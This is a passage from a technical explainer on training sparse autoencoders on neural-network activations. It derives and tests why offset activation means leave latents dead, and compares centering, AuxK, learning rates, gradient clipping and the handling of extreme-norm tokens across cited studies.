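The dot product of a random unit vector with a fixed vector v is approximately normal, with a standard deviation of ‖v‖/√n. Shifts therefore have a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√n across latents, while a typical latent's signal has a standard deviation of ‖σ‖/√n across tokens. The shifts are γ times as spread out as the signals. The width n cancels in this ratio, so a given γ has the same effect in AlphaFold3 (n = 384) and the genomic model Evo1 (n = 4,096).

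### Pre-activations that are always negative

A latent with a negative shift can still fire if its signal is large enough on at least one token. In a sample of N tokens, a normally distributed signal exceeds C standard deviations about once, where

C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N)

and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. For N = 100,000, C is about 4.26. It is 3.72 for 10,000 tokens and 4.75 for a million, so the sample size matters little.

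Simon and colleagues count a latent as dead if its shift is below −C‖σ‖/√n. Dividing this cutoff by the standard deviation of the shifts, ‖μ‖/√n, turns it into −C/γ. The share of latents that fall below it is

share dead by ReLU = Φ(−C/γ)

As γ grows, the share of latents that are never positive approaches 50%, because half of all random rows point away from the mean. By symmetry, an equal share is positive on every token. At γ = 15, about 39% of latents are never positive and another 39% always are, leaving 22% whose sign depends on the input.

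### Latents that never reach the top k

The requirement is stricter in a TopK SAE. With k = 64 and 8,192 latents, a latent must rank in the top 0.8% on at least one token to avoid being dead. When γ is large, the signals barely change the ranking, so nearly the same 64 latents are active on every token, namely those whose encoder rows align best with the mean.

To survive, another latent must exceed a cutoff that only a fraction k/M of the shifts exceed, where M is the number of latents. In units of the shifts' standard deviation, that cutoff is

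t = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/M)

or about 2.42 for this SAE. A latent is dead if even its largest signal leaves it below the cutoff:

w·μ < t‖μ‖/√n − C‖σ‖/√n

Dividing by ‖μ‖/√n again gives

share dead by TopK = Φ(t − C/γ)

This share includes the latents that are always negative, so adding the two results would count those latents twice.

The derivation leaves the signals out of the cutoff, which is a poor approximation at low γ. On synthetic data, Simon and colleagues found that the TopK formula becomes tight only above γ ≈ 3. Including the signals in the spread of the pre-activations roughly corrects for this and multiplies t by √(1 + 1/γ²). The last column of the table uses this correction, which isn't part of their derivation.

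| Offset ratio γ | Dead by ReLU | Dead by TopK | Dead by TopK, corrected cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 0% | 3% | 20% |
| 3 | 8% | 84% | 87% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% | 95% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% | 98% |

Making the dictionary 16 times as large only about doubles the number of latents that can fire at initialization. At γ = 5, about 480 of the 8,192 latents can fire. With 131,072 latents and the same k, t rises to 3.30 and 99.3% of latents are dead, so about 950 can fire.

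### Why rescaling doesn't help

Rescaling multiplies ‖μ‖ and ‖σ‖ by the same constant, so γ stays the same. If the biases are zero, it also preserves the signs and ranks of the pre-activations, so switching from an average norm of √n to a mean squared norm of 1 leaves the same latents dead in a ReLU or TopK SAE. A JumpReLU SAE starts with positive thresholds, so the scale can affect which positive pre-activations pass, but it can't make a negative pre-activation positive.

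Subtracting the mean removes the shift and reduces γ to zero. Without centering, rescaling can still affect how quickly training revives the dead latents, because the decoder bias learns a mean with a large norm slowly.

### Tests on synthetic data and 454 layers

To control γ directly, Simon and colleagues generated activations with 50 coordinates. Each sample combined 5 of 100 random feature directions, with a constant added to one coordinate. Raising the constant increased γ from about 1 to 50, and the number of dead latents rose at every step. The observed ReLU deaths closely matched Φ(−C/γ).

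Varying the standard deviations instead, with the mean held fixed, produced death rates on the same curves. This supports the claim that the ratio of the mean to the standard deviations matters, not the size of the mean alone. The death rate also rose with γ for every tested combination of k (5 to 100) and dictionary size (10 to 100 times the input width).

The larger test covered 454 model-layer pairs from the 19 models used to compare the median and the mean. Without any fitting, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with ReLU deaths and 0.89 with TopK deaths. γ therefore puts the layers in nearly the right order, but a rank correlation doesn't measure whether the predicted percentages are accurate. Layers of the same model tend to resemble one another, so the pairs amount to fewer than 454 independent tests, although the relationship also holds within model families.

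Only 39 of the pairs come from GPT-2 and Pythia, the suite's text-generating models. The study therefore provides a lot of evidence about how an offset affects an SAE, but little about how often large offsets occur in current language models. Measuring γ on a sample of activations is a quick way to check whether a particular layer has a large offset.

Simon and colleagues apply LayerNorm to each token's activation before computing γ, even when the SAE itself trains on the original activations. Otherwise, a few activations with very large norms would distort γ by increasing ‖σ‖ more than ‖μ‖. These differences in norm don't affect which latents are dead at initialization, because multiplying a token's activation by a positive number doesn't change which latents rank highest on that token.

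LayerNorm raised γ by a median factor of 1.1 in ESM3, 2.5 in GPT-2 and 5.3 in the vision model DINOv3-7B. When γ was computed from raw activations, DINOv3-7B layers with a higher γ had fewer dead latents (rank correlation −0.61), the opposite of the expected relationship. Someone who computes γ this way could therefore wrongly conclude that a layer will have few dead latents.

### Dead latents before and after centering

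If a large mean causes latents to start dead, centering the activations should prevent it. When Simon and colleagues centered them, the share of latents dead at initialization fell from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3.

The difference lasted through training. In a middle layer of ESM3 with γ ≈ 8, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of training when activations were not centered, compared with almost none when they were.

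Centering made little difference to the trained SAEs for GPT-2 and Pythia, which have low offset ratios, although the SAEs on some of their layers start with dead latents. In layer 11 of GPT-2, 33% of latents were dead at initialization without centering and none were with it. But full training could produce SAEs with no dead latents on every language model where it was run, so a modest number of latents that start dead can recover during training.

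Centering also reduced the share of dead latents in JumpReLU SAEs, from 63% to zero on DINOv2-L and from 68% to zero on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. Centered JumpReLU SAEs had no dead latents on AlphaFold3 and Evo1 either, but their L0 was above 640 when the target was 64. Those SAEs were no longer sparse, so their lack of dead latents doesn't count as a success.

### Heavy tails keep some latents alive

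The formulas assume that signals follow a normal distribution. If extreme signals are more common than under that distribution, some latents with a very negative shift will still fire occasionally. In layer 29 of ESM3, the median latent's largest signal over 100,000 samples was 8.0 standard deviations, compared with the 4.3 expected under a normal distribution. A latent with a shift of −6 standard deviations would therefore be alive in that layer, although it would be dead under the formulas.

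For example, replacing C with 8 lowers the predicted share of ReLU deaths at γ = 10 from 33% to 21%. Simon and colleagues observed gaps of 5% to 15% in the protein models ESM3 and ESM2-650M, in layers with γ between about 5 and 15. They treat Φ(−C/γ) as an upper bound for ReLU deaths and recommend checking each coordinate's kurtosis, which measures how heavy its tails are. The formula is close when the excess kurtosis, which is zero for a normal distribution, is below about 0.3.

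### Variance in only a few directions

Centering fails more seriously on Evo1. It lowers the share of dead latents at initialization from 96% to 73%, and about 58% are still dead after training. After centering, no latent has a pre-activation that is always negative, so the remaining dead latents are all dead because they never rank in the top k.

The cause is that 4 of Evo1's 4,096 principal components account for 99% of the variance. Principal components are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. In the extreme case where all the variance lay along one direction, each latent's pre-activation would be its alignment with that direction times the token's position along it. The 64 latents with the largest positive alignment would fire on every token on one side of the center, and the 64 with the most negative alignment would fire on every token on the other side.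 Only 128 of 8,192 latents could fire, even though γ would be zero.

Simon and colleagues summarize how variance is spread across components with the effective rank, the exponential of the entropy of the components' shares of the variance. If r components have equal variance and the rest have none, the effective rank is r. For Evo1 it is about 3. The table shows the share of latents dead at initialization in some of the layers they examined.

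| Model and layer | Effective rank as a share of width | Dead before centering | Dead after centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 45.5% | 32.7% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT, layer 5 | 37.6% | 67.5% | 0.0% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 18 | 31.1% | 10.3% | 0.0% |
| ESM3, layer 1 | 1.44% | 98.9% | 20.8% |
| DINOv2-L, layer 1 | 1.30% | 55.8% | 2.3% |
| DINOv3-7B, layer 1 | 0.12% | 74.6% | 23.5% |
| Evo1, layer 14 | 0.07% | 95.9% | 73.0% |

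The researchers suggest that centering leaves many latents dead when the effective rank is below about 2% of the width. This threshold is more a warning sign than a rule, because three of the eight listed layers below 2%, including the one from DINOv2-L, had fewer than 3% of latents dead after centering. In every listed layer above 2%, centering left at most 1% dead.

Gradually equalizing the variance of Evo1's principal components reduced the share of dead latents from 73% to zero, which is good evidence that the concentration of variance made these latents dead. Equalizing the variance completely is called whitening, and it also changes how much each direction counts in the reconstruction loss.

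A milder version of the problem appears in language models. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge et al., 2025) found that attention outputs have an effective rank of about 60% of the width, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. The paper calculates effective rank from the components' standard deviations instead of their variances, which makes the spread look more even, so these percentages aren't comparable with those in the table. Among the Llama Scope SAEs, those trained on activations with a lower effective rank had more dead latents.

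Their remedy is to initialize the encoder and decoder directions in the subspace where the activations vary most. Together with a different optimizer, this reduced dead latents from 87% to below 1% in an SAE with a million latents on Llama 3.1 8B's attention outputs. It didn't work well on Evo1, where Simon and colleagues found that few latents died only when they confined all of them to one or two dimensions, which defeats the purpose of a large dictionary.

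### Deaths from strong sparsity pressure

Latents can also die during training, even if none are dead at the start. Simon and colleagues trained centered ReLU SAEs on layer 37 of Stable Diffusion 3.5 with different L1 coefficients, and about 80% of latents died at a coefficient of 0.1. Centering can't prevent this, because the L1 penalty pushes latent activations toward zero no matter where the data are centered. Very high learning rates can also kill latents.

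A tight limit on the number of active latents can also increase the number of dead ones. In *SynthSAEBench*, BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest activations across a whole batch, had more dead latents at an L0 of 15, even with an extra loss to revive dead latents. The rise was steeper in Matryoshka SAEs, which also train smaller parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own. Many of these latents still fired occasionally, but too rarely to count as alive.

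### What AuxK can revive

Many TopK recipes use AuxK, an extra loss that Gao and colleagues introduced. AuxK treats a latent as dead if it hasn't fired for a set number of tokens, typically 10 million. On each token, it uses the 512 dead latents with the largest pre-activations to reconstruct the main SAE's error. The training loss includes the squared error of this second reconstruction, weighted by 1/32, so latents outside the top k can receive a gradient.

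Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures. On GPT-2, most of the reduction came from AuxK and from initializing the encoder parallel to the decoder. Their largest SAE, with 16 million latents, used both methods and had only 7% dead latents. But they also initialized the pre-encoder bias at the geometric median, which removed most of the offset before training began. Their results therefore show that AuxK reduces latent death from other causes, but they don't show that it can replace centering.

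AuxK can be very effective in some settings. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which trains SAEs on text embeddings for medical search, found that AuxK reduced the average number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38 out of 9,216. This suggests that most of the dead latents had pre-activations that were too small to make the top k, rather than always negative.

AuxK doesn't directly help a permanently negative latent, because it applies a ReLU before the second reconstruction, so the latent contributes zero and receives no gradient. In the ESM3 layer with γ ≈ 8, AuxK reduced the final share of dead latents from about 75% to 25%, where it leveled off, while centering kept the share near zero.

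Simon and colleagues traced much of AuxK's benefit to an indirect effect. Early in training, the latents most aligned with the mean grow until they can reconstruct it. Their activations then fall, which lowers the top-k cutoff and lets other latents in. This also pushes some latents below zero. On synthetic data with γ = 20, one new ReLU death occurred for every two latents that escaped TopK death. AuxK prevented nearly all of these new deaths by giving the vulnerable latents a gradient. By γ = 30, AuxK no longer helped, and most of the permanently negative latents had been negative from the start.

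*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026), which trains SAEs on vision-language models, reports the same problem. Removing the ReLU from the AuxK path failed because large negative values made the AuxK reconstruction 7 to 14 times as large as the error it was supposed to match. The paper instead multiplies negative pre-activations by 0.01, which keeps them small but gives the latents a gradient. A synthetic check confirmed that the gradient was no longer zero, but it did not show that the latents revive on real activations with a large offset.

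Anthropic's penalty on latents that don't fire is another option. Anthropic describes it as giving every inactive latent a gradient, which would include those with negative pre-activations.

Reviving dead latents may not improve the SAE much. In their largest SAEs on attention outputs, Wang and colleagues found fewer dead latents with AuxK than with their own initialization alone, but reconstruction was worse with AuxK. The latents that AuxK revived fired but contributed little.

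## Learning rates, optimizer steps and slow biases

Latents whose pre-activations are always negative recover only if the pre-encoder bias moves toward the activation mean. Rescaling the activations changes how far the bias has to move but hardly changes the size of the optimizer's steps.

### Steps of a nearly fixed size

Most SAE recipes use the optimizer Adam. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient g and another of its square. It then changes the parameter by

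step = −α × (average of g) ÷ (√(average of g²) + δ)

where α is the learning rate and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the gradient is 0.002 on every step, the fraction is almost exactly 1, and the parameter moves by α. If the gradient is 200 on every step, the parameter still moves by α. The steps get smaller when the gradient keeps changing sign, because positive and negative values cancel in the first average but not in the second.

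The farthest a parameter can usually travel is therefore about α times the number of steps.

### Which parameters carry the data's units

When the activations grow by a factor of s, the equivalent SAE has the same encoder weights and unit-length decoder directions, but its biases and thresholds are s times as large. If the code stores the logarithm of each threshold, the starting and final values both shift by ln s, so the distance between them doesn't change.

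A learning rate of 0.0001 therefore has the same effect on the weights at any scale. For a bias, a step of 0.0001 is a ten-thousandth of the way to an offset of 1, but only a ten-millionth of the way to an offset of 1,000. Two training runs at different scales match step by step only if the learning rate of the biases and plain thresholds grows in proportion to s and the other learning rates stay the same.

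Gao and colleagues give this rule for the pre-encoder bias, but add that in practice the learning rate can vary over an extremely wide range with little effect on quality. Their bias starts at the geometric median of activations scaled to length 1, so training has to move it very little. The learning rate probably matters more when a bias starts at zero and the offset is large.

Dividing the squared error by the average norm, as in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, doesn't speed up the biases, because Adam's updates don't depend on the overall size of the loss. With plain gradient descent, the problem is instead that the weights' gradients grow as s², so their learning rate has to shrink by that factor, while the biases' learning rate can stay the same.

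How quickly a threshold can change depends on whether the code stores the threshold itself or its logarithm. Lieberum and colleagues start every threshold at 0.001 and use a learning rate of 0.00007. Suppose a threshold has to rise to 0.024, the value derived earlier for λ = 0.0006. If the code stores the threshold itself, this can take about 330 steps. If it stores the logarithm, the parameter has to move by ln 24, or about 3.2, which takes at least 45,000 steps. If the activations and both threshold values are 100 times as large, the first method needs 33,000 steps and the second still needs 45,000.

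### How far a bias can travel

Anthropic's 2024 defaults are a learning rate of 0.00005 and 200,000 steps, with a linear decay to zero over the last fifth of training. A bias coordinate can move 8 units in the first 160,000 steps and 1 more during the decay. This total of 9 units is more than enough for an offset of about 1 in each coordinate, but it is only 0.2% of an offset of 4,800.

Under Anthropic's √n convention, the typical coordinate is about 1, but an offset concentrated in one coordinate can be much larger. The table uses an invented layer with n = 2,304, a mean of length 4,800 and a typical deviation from the mean of 960, so γ = 5. It gives the minimum number of steps for a bias that starts at zero to reach the mean at a constant learning rate of 0.00005.

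| Scale of the activations | Offset in one coordinate | Offset spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 96 million | 2 million |
| Average norm √n | 940,000 | 20,000 |
| Mean squared norm 1 | 20,000 | 400 |

Under the √n convention, the concentrated offset still has length 47, so Anthropic's defaults would cover at most 19% of it. The offsets that Simon and colleagues found in protein models lie in a few coordinates, so they are closer to the first column than to the second.

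When activations have a mean squared norm of 1, their mean can't be longer than 1, however few coordinates it occupies. Lieberum and colleagues train for 4 to 16 billion tokens in batches of 4,096, which takes about 980,000 to 3.9 million steps. Their biases can move between 68 and 273 units in that time, far more than they need. The two conventions differ in practice because published recipes use one learning rate for all parameters instead of converting it for the biases.

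For the invented layer, training at a mean squared norm of 1 with a learning rate of 0.00007 is equivalent to training on raw activations with 0.00007 for the weights and 0.34 for the biases. Someone who wants to keep the raw activations can set these two rates separately, provided the other settings are also converted. If the raw norm were only 0.01, the biases could instead move too fast, because a step of 0.00007 would be about a third of a typical coordinate.

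Other recipes allow very different distances. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) uses a learning rate of 0.0003 for 20,000 steps by default across ten language models. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses the same rate on two Gemma models and one Qwen model, but for about 240,000 steps. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* trains on 100 million examples in batches of 16,384, or about 6,100 steps. In the table, decaying learning rates are assumed to end at zero.

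| Recipe | Learning rate | Steps | Farthest a bias coordinate can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | 0.00005 | 200,000 | 9 |
| Lieberum and colleagues, shortest runs | 0.00007 | 980,000 | 68 |
| *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* | 0.0003 | 240,000 | 66 |
| Delisle and Tan | 0.0003 | 20,000 | 6 |
| *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, one setting from its sweep | 0.001 | 6,100 | 3 |

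Whether a distance is enough depends on the size of the offset at the scale of the training data. A distance of 6 is enough for any offset when the mean squared norm is 1, but not for a raw offset in the hundreds.

Batch size also matters, because larger batches give fewer steps for the same number of tokens. Gao and colleagues use batches of 131,072 tokens for most experiments. At that size, four billion tokens give about 30,500 steps, and with a learning rate of 0.00007 a bias could move only 2.1 units instead of 68.

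Anthropic's 2025 recipe raises the default learning rate to 0.0002 and the batch size to 32,768. With 200,000 steps and the same decay, a bias could move 36 units.

### Gradient clipping and the constant δ

Many recipes also clip the gradient. If the combined gradient of all parameters is longer than a fixed limit, clipping shortens it to that limit. Anthropic uses a limit of 1, and Stevens reports no problems with the same value. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) uses 0.75 with a learning rate of 0.0005.

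Clipping affects Adam's updates because it shortens some gradients more than others, whereas shortening them all by the same factor would make no difference. The scale of the activations determines which gradients are shortened more. Suppose two batches have gradients of length 0.5 and 5. Clipping them to a maximum length of 1 reduces the ratio between them from 10 to 2. If the activations are ten times as large, the weights' gradients are 100 times as large, so both are clipped to length 1. If the activations are a tenth as large, neither gradient reaches the limit, and the ratio stays at 10.

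The gradient-clipping limit should scale with s² to keep clipping roughly the same. In the worked example at n = 2,304, a limit of 1 under the √n convention corresponds to about 0.0004 at a mean squared norm of 1, so keeping the limit at 1 after switching to that scale would probably leave gradients unclipped. The match is approximate because the biases' gradients scale with s rather than s².

Gao and colleagues needed gradient clipping to keep their GPT-4 SAEs from diverging at higher learning rates, although they trained SAEs on GPT-2 small without it. Clipping made a substantial difference when they trained for the lowest error at a given compute budget, but not when they trained to convergence.

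If the gradients are much smaller than the constant δ, which most code calls epsilon, Adam's steps shrink along with them. For example, with δ = 10⁻⁸, a steady weight gradient of 10⁻⁵ gives a step of almost the full learning rate. Moving from the √n convention to a mean squared norm of 1 in the worked example makes that gradient 2,500 times smaller, which cuts the step to about 29% of the learning rate. Gao and colleagues found that averaging over a batch can make gradients small enough for this to matter. They used a δ of 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ in many experiments and an even smaller one in some of their largest runs.

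### The latents learn the mean first

Simon and colleagues measured how quickly a bias learns the mean on their synthetic data, where the offset lies in a single coordinate. With γ at 5 or below, the bias reached about 99% of the mean within 200,000 steps. With γ near 20, it reached only about 90% after 2 million steps. With γ at 30 or above, it reached 50% to 70%, and 75% to 90% of latents were still dead.

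They also trained with the bias frozen. Latents that had died because their pre-activations were not in the top k revived almost as before, but those with permanently negative pre-activations stayed dead for the whole run. This is good evidence that reviving the second group depends on training the bias. AuxK didn't make the bias learn noticeably faster at any tested γ.

Raising the offset in these runs increases both γ and the length of the mean. To separate the two, Simon and colleagues held γ at 20 and varied the mean's length from 10 to 200. At initialization, the ratio of the encoder weights' gradient on the offset coordinate to the encoder bias's gradient grew linearly with the mean's length, because the input multiplies the weights but not the bias.

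Adam largely cancels differences in gradient size, so this ratio alone can't explain the slow bias. Simon and colleagues therefore repeated the test with SignSGD, which uses only the sign of each gradient and moves every parameter by the same amount. The latents learned the mean within a few thousand steps at every length. The bias reached about 60% of a mean of length 10 after a million steps and barely moved toward a mean of length 200, where the same 6 units would be only 3% of the distance.

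The effect of an optimizer step of a given size depends on which parameter it changes. If the offset coordinate is 200, changing an encoder weight on that coordinate by 0.001 changes the latent's pre-activation by 0.2, while changing the bias by 0.001 changes the reconstruction by 0.001. A larger mean increases the effect of the same weight change and also increases the distance the bias has to move.

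The latents then slow the bias down further. Once they reconstruct the mean, the error no longer points consistently toward it, so the bias's gradient loses its steady direction. Simon and colleagues tested this at γ = 20 by freezing all the weights and training only the bias. The bias reached about 99% of the mean within 120,000 steps, compared with only about 87% after a million steps when the latents trained as usual.

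### Equal γ, different norms

The same problem appears on real activations. After 100,000 steps, the bias had learned less than 0.3% of the mean on AlphaFold3, on layer 37 of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and on layer 30 of ESM3. The raw mean on AlphaFold3 has a length of about 80,000. Simon and colleagues tried learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.001. At the highest rate, a coordinate of the bias can move only about 100 units in 100,000 steps, which would be 0.125% of the distance if a single coordinate held the whole offset.

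A comparison between two models suggests that the length of the mean affects recovery separately from γ. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have γ ≈ 15 and start with about 98% of latents dead. But the mean is about 160 times as long in AlphaFold3 as in ESM3, where its length is about 500. After the same amount of training, 98% of latents were still dead on AlphaFold3, compared with 83% on ESM3.

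This result is consistent with the limit on how far the bias can travel, but the two models differ in many other ways, and most latents were dead even with the shorter mean. The comparison also doesn't show the effect of multiplying AlphaFold3's activations by a single constant. Algebraically, this would speed up the bias relative to the data. At a mean squared norm of 1, the bias would have to travel at most 1 unit, which takes 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001 if the gradient keeps its direction. But the latents could still learn the mean first, since many of them can contribute to it at once.

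The synthetic runs with γ fixed are the closest test of this, because lengthening the mean at fixed γ increases the variation by the same factor, much as rescaling would. However, those runs measured how much of the mean the bias learned, not how many latents survived or what they represented. Simon and colleagues don't report training the same SAE on the same real activations with and without a single rescaling constant. Starting the bias at the center avoids this uncertainty, because the bias then has almost nothing to learn at any scale.

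### Learning rates with and without centering

If a slow bias is the problem, a higher learning rate should help. Simon and colleagues tested learning rates spanning two orders of magnitude on synthetic data with γ = 40, using SAEs with 8,192 latents and k = 64. Without centering, more than 84% of latents were dead at every learning rate except the highest, with or without AuxK. With centering, fewer than 6% were dead at every rate, and the SAEs recovered the true feature directions almost perfectly. On real models, the share of dead latents also varied widely with the learning rate before centering and stayed low afterward.

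Centering therefore makes it easier to choose a learning rate, at least when the offset is large. It is less clear how well centering protects against very high rates. Simon and colleagues also cite the same sweep as evidence that the learning rate alone can raise the share of dead latents from near zero to over 90%, regardless of preprocessing. That claim is hard to reconcile with the finding that, after centering, fewer than 6% of latents were dead at every learning rate.

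High learning rates can kill latents because a large update may overshoot and push a latent's pre-activation below zero on every token. Adam adds a risk for latents that rarely fire. When a latent hasn't fired for a long time, both of Adam's running averages for it are close to zero, and the average of the squared gradient responds more slowly to a new gradient than the average of the gradient does. With Adam's usual settings, a single batch in which the latent fires can then move its parameters by about 32 times the learning rate over the following steps. SparseAdam updates the averages only for latents with a nonzero gradient. Wang and colleagues used it to reduce dead latents, and Simon and colleagues point to it as a complement to centering.

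### Transfer between layers, widths and models

No published experiments appear to measure the best SAE learning rate on several layers or models with and without rescaling. The main evidence comes from large releases that use one rate throughout. Lieberum and colleagues trained every SAE in Gemma Scope, from 16,000 to a million latents, at a learning rate of 0.00007. McDougall and colleagues kept that rate for Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and they credit rescaling with making hyperparameters transfer more reliably. These releases show that one rate can work well enough on rescaled activations, but not that it is the best rate for each SAE or that it would have failed on raw activations.

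The evidence on dictionary size is more direct. Gao and colleagues found that the largest learning rate that converges falls as one over the square root of the number of latents. Going from 16,384 latents to about a million would lower that limit by a factor of 8. A single rate below the larger dictionary's limit can still work for both, but the smaller SAE may then train more slowly than necessary. Gao and colleagues also found that the best rate for training to convergence was about a quarter of the best rate for a limited compute budget, so two good recipes can use different rates because they stop training at different points.

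The blog post *Applying μTransfer to Scale Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proposes a steeper rule but reports no experiments. It adapts μTransfer, a method for tuning a small network and using the same settings on a larger one. The rule divides most learning rates by the growth in the number of latents, which would be 64-fold in the same example. It leaves the decoder bias's learning rate unchanged but divides the whole output, including that bias, by 64. The bias would then have to grow 64 times as large to produce the same offset, so learning the offset would take 64 times as long.

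The closest theory is in *Hyperparameter Transfer for Dense Associative Memories* (Holtzman, Krotov and Hanin, 2026), which studies networks that recover stored patterns from noisy inputs. One step of such a network resembles an SAE whose decoder is the transpose of its encoder. Their design divides the weights' contribution by √n, where n is the network's width, and the same Adam learning rates then suit networks of different sizes. For an SAE without that division, the corresponding rule would scale the weights' learning rate as 1/√n and keep the biases' rate fixed.

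That rule assumes that the typical input coordinate stays the same size as the network grows, as it does under the √n convention. At a mean squared norm of 1, the biases' rate would also fall as 1/√n, so a single rate could serve both. That rate would need to be about 2.4 times lower at n = 4,608 than at n = 768. Holtzman and colleagues tested their rules on synthetic data and images of handwritten digits, without a sparsity penalty. They also found that "centering" was essential for stable training with ReLU, but they mean subtracting the average across hidden units, which does not remove a dataset's mean.

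## Tokens with extreme norms and per-token normalization

A single rescaling constant works well when most tokens have similar norms. But in many language models, a small share of tokens have norms tens or hundreds of times larger than the rest. These tokens can largely determine the constant, the mean and the reconstruction score.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

The extreme norms come from massive activations. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines these as single coordinates whose magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was about 2,600 and the median was 0.2. At most four of the roughly 40,000 values in a short passage met this definition.

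In LLaMA2-7B, these values always appear in the same two coordinates, on the starting token and on the first period or line break. In GPT-2 they appear only on the starting token, while in Mistral-7B they also appear on other punctuation and on words such as "and" and "of".

Extreme norms also appear suddenly. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that one or two early blocks add the extreme values, the residual stream carries them through the middle layers, and a few late blocks cancel them. In Qwen3 8B, the MLP in the seventh of 36 layers adds them, and the MLPs in the last two layers remove them. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the trigger to a single coordinate of the input to this kind of MLP. SAEs on the first few layers may therefore need no special treatment, while those on middle layers of the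 same model do.

The same tokens usually act as attention sinks: later tokens attend heavily to them regardless of their content. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set four massive values in LLaMA2-7B to zero, average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69% to 37%. Replacing the values with their averages left accuracy unchanged, so they work much like fixed biases. They carry very little information about the text, but a reconstruction that gets them wrong can badly degrade the model's output.

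### How 0.8% of tokens distort the constant

Suppose 0.8% of tokens, or about one per 128-token passage, have norm 10,000 and the rest have norm 100. The average norm is 0.008 × 10,000 + 0.992 × 100, or about 179. The mean squared norm is about 810,000, so the root mean square is about 900. The table shows how each convention scales the ordinary tokens when n = 2,304. The last two rows compare the result with a constant estimated from ordinary tokens alone.

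| Quantity | Average norm √n | Mean squared norm 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended norm | 48 | 1 |
| Actual norm of ordinary tokens | 26.8 | 0.11 |
| L1 coefficient acts stronger by | 1.8 | 9 |
| L0 coefficient acts stronger by | 3.2 | 81 |

With activations rescaled to a mean squared norm of 1, an L0 coefficient of 0.0006 would require each active latent to account for 4.9% of an ordinary token's squared norm instead of the intended 0.06%. At most 20 orthogonal latents could then be worth activating on such a token.

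Estimating the constant from ordinary tokens gives those tokens the intended size, but the extreme tokens in this example still account for 98.8% of the total squared norm, because rescaling doesn't change their share. If they stay in the training data, most of the squared error comes from them until the SAE has learned to reconstruct them.

### Leaving out special tokens

The simplest remedy is to identify start, end and padding tokens by their IDs and drop their activations before computing the mean and the scaling constant. Lieberum and colleagues drop these activations from both training and evaluation. For the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, they also drop the fixed prefix that opens the user's turn, because its tokens are the same in every document and their activations have much larger norms.

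Dropping a token that is the same in every text, such as a start marker, loses very little information. But GPT-2's usual setup adds no start marker, so dropping the first position removes an actual word or piece of a word. The trained SAE will also be unreliable at any position left out of training, so a researcher who inserts its reconstructions into the language model should keep the original activations at those positions.

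Delisle and Tan tested how much dropping the first position helps by measuring the share of variance along the first principal component (PC1), the direction in which activations vary most. Extreme tokens tend to point in nearly the same direction, so they can make PC1 dominate. In the 0.8% example, they would give it almost 99% of the variance if they all had the same activation. These are the measured shares in passages of up to 128 tokens:

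| Model | All tokens | First position dropped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start marker added | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |

Dropping one position nearly eliminates the problem in GPT-2 and in Llama with its usual start marker, but hardly changes Qwen-2.5-7B. A few remaining extreme tokens are enough for the problem to persist. If extreme tokens have a norm of 10,000 and ordinary tokens have a norm of 100, leaving in one extreme token per 10,000 doubles the mean squared norm.

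Llama's result also depends on whether the text includes the start marker. Without it, other tokens apparently take on extreme norms, and dropping the first position no longer helps much. In Gemma-2-2B, dropping all special tokens as well as the first position lowered PC1's share to 14.9%. This suggests that the start marker was not always in the first position, which can happen when software pads short passages on the left. Finding the marker by its token ID is safer than assuming that it comes first.

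### Filtering by norm

Filtering removes extreme tokens wherever they occur. It takes four steps:

1. Compute the norms of a sample of activations and take their median.
2. Choose a cutoff, such as 10 times the median.
3. Drop every activation above the cutoff.
4. Compute the mean and the rescaling constant from what remains.

The order matters for the mean as well as the constant. If the extreme tokens in the 0.8% example all point in the same direction, including them in the mean would give ordinary tokens, whose norm is 100, a shared offset of 80 after centering.

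The Qwen team filters out activations with extreme norms to keep training stable. *Qwen-Scope* reports that extreme norms are most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token, but does not give the cutoff. Delisle and Tan therefore tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm on Qwen3-8B. At layers 7 and 18, all three removed the same 0.8% of activations, about one per 128-token passage.

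At layer 30, the two lower cutoffs still removed 0.8% of tokens, which left PC1 with 8% of the variance. The highest cutoff removed no tokens, and PC1's share was 75%. A cutoff that works in the middle of a model can therefore fail near the end, where extreme tokens stand out less from the rest.

Filtering has the same drawback as dropping special tokens, but the affected positions are harder to predict. Anyone using the SAE needs to know the cutoff and apply it to new activations. A filtered word may also carry information about the text that the SAE never learns to represent.

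### Giving every token the same length

Per-token normalization keeps all the tokens but removes the differences in their norms. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI subtract the coordinate mean a from an activation x, divide the result by its length r, and train the SAE on the resulting unit vector u.

If û is the SAE's output, the reconstruction of the original activation is

x̂ = rû + a(1, 1, …, 1)

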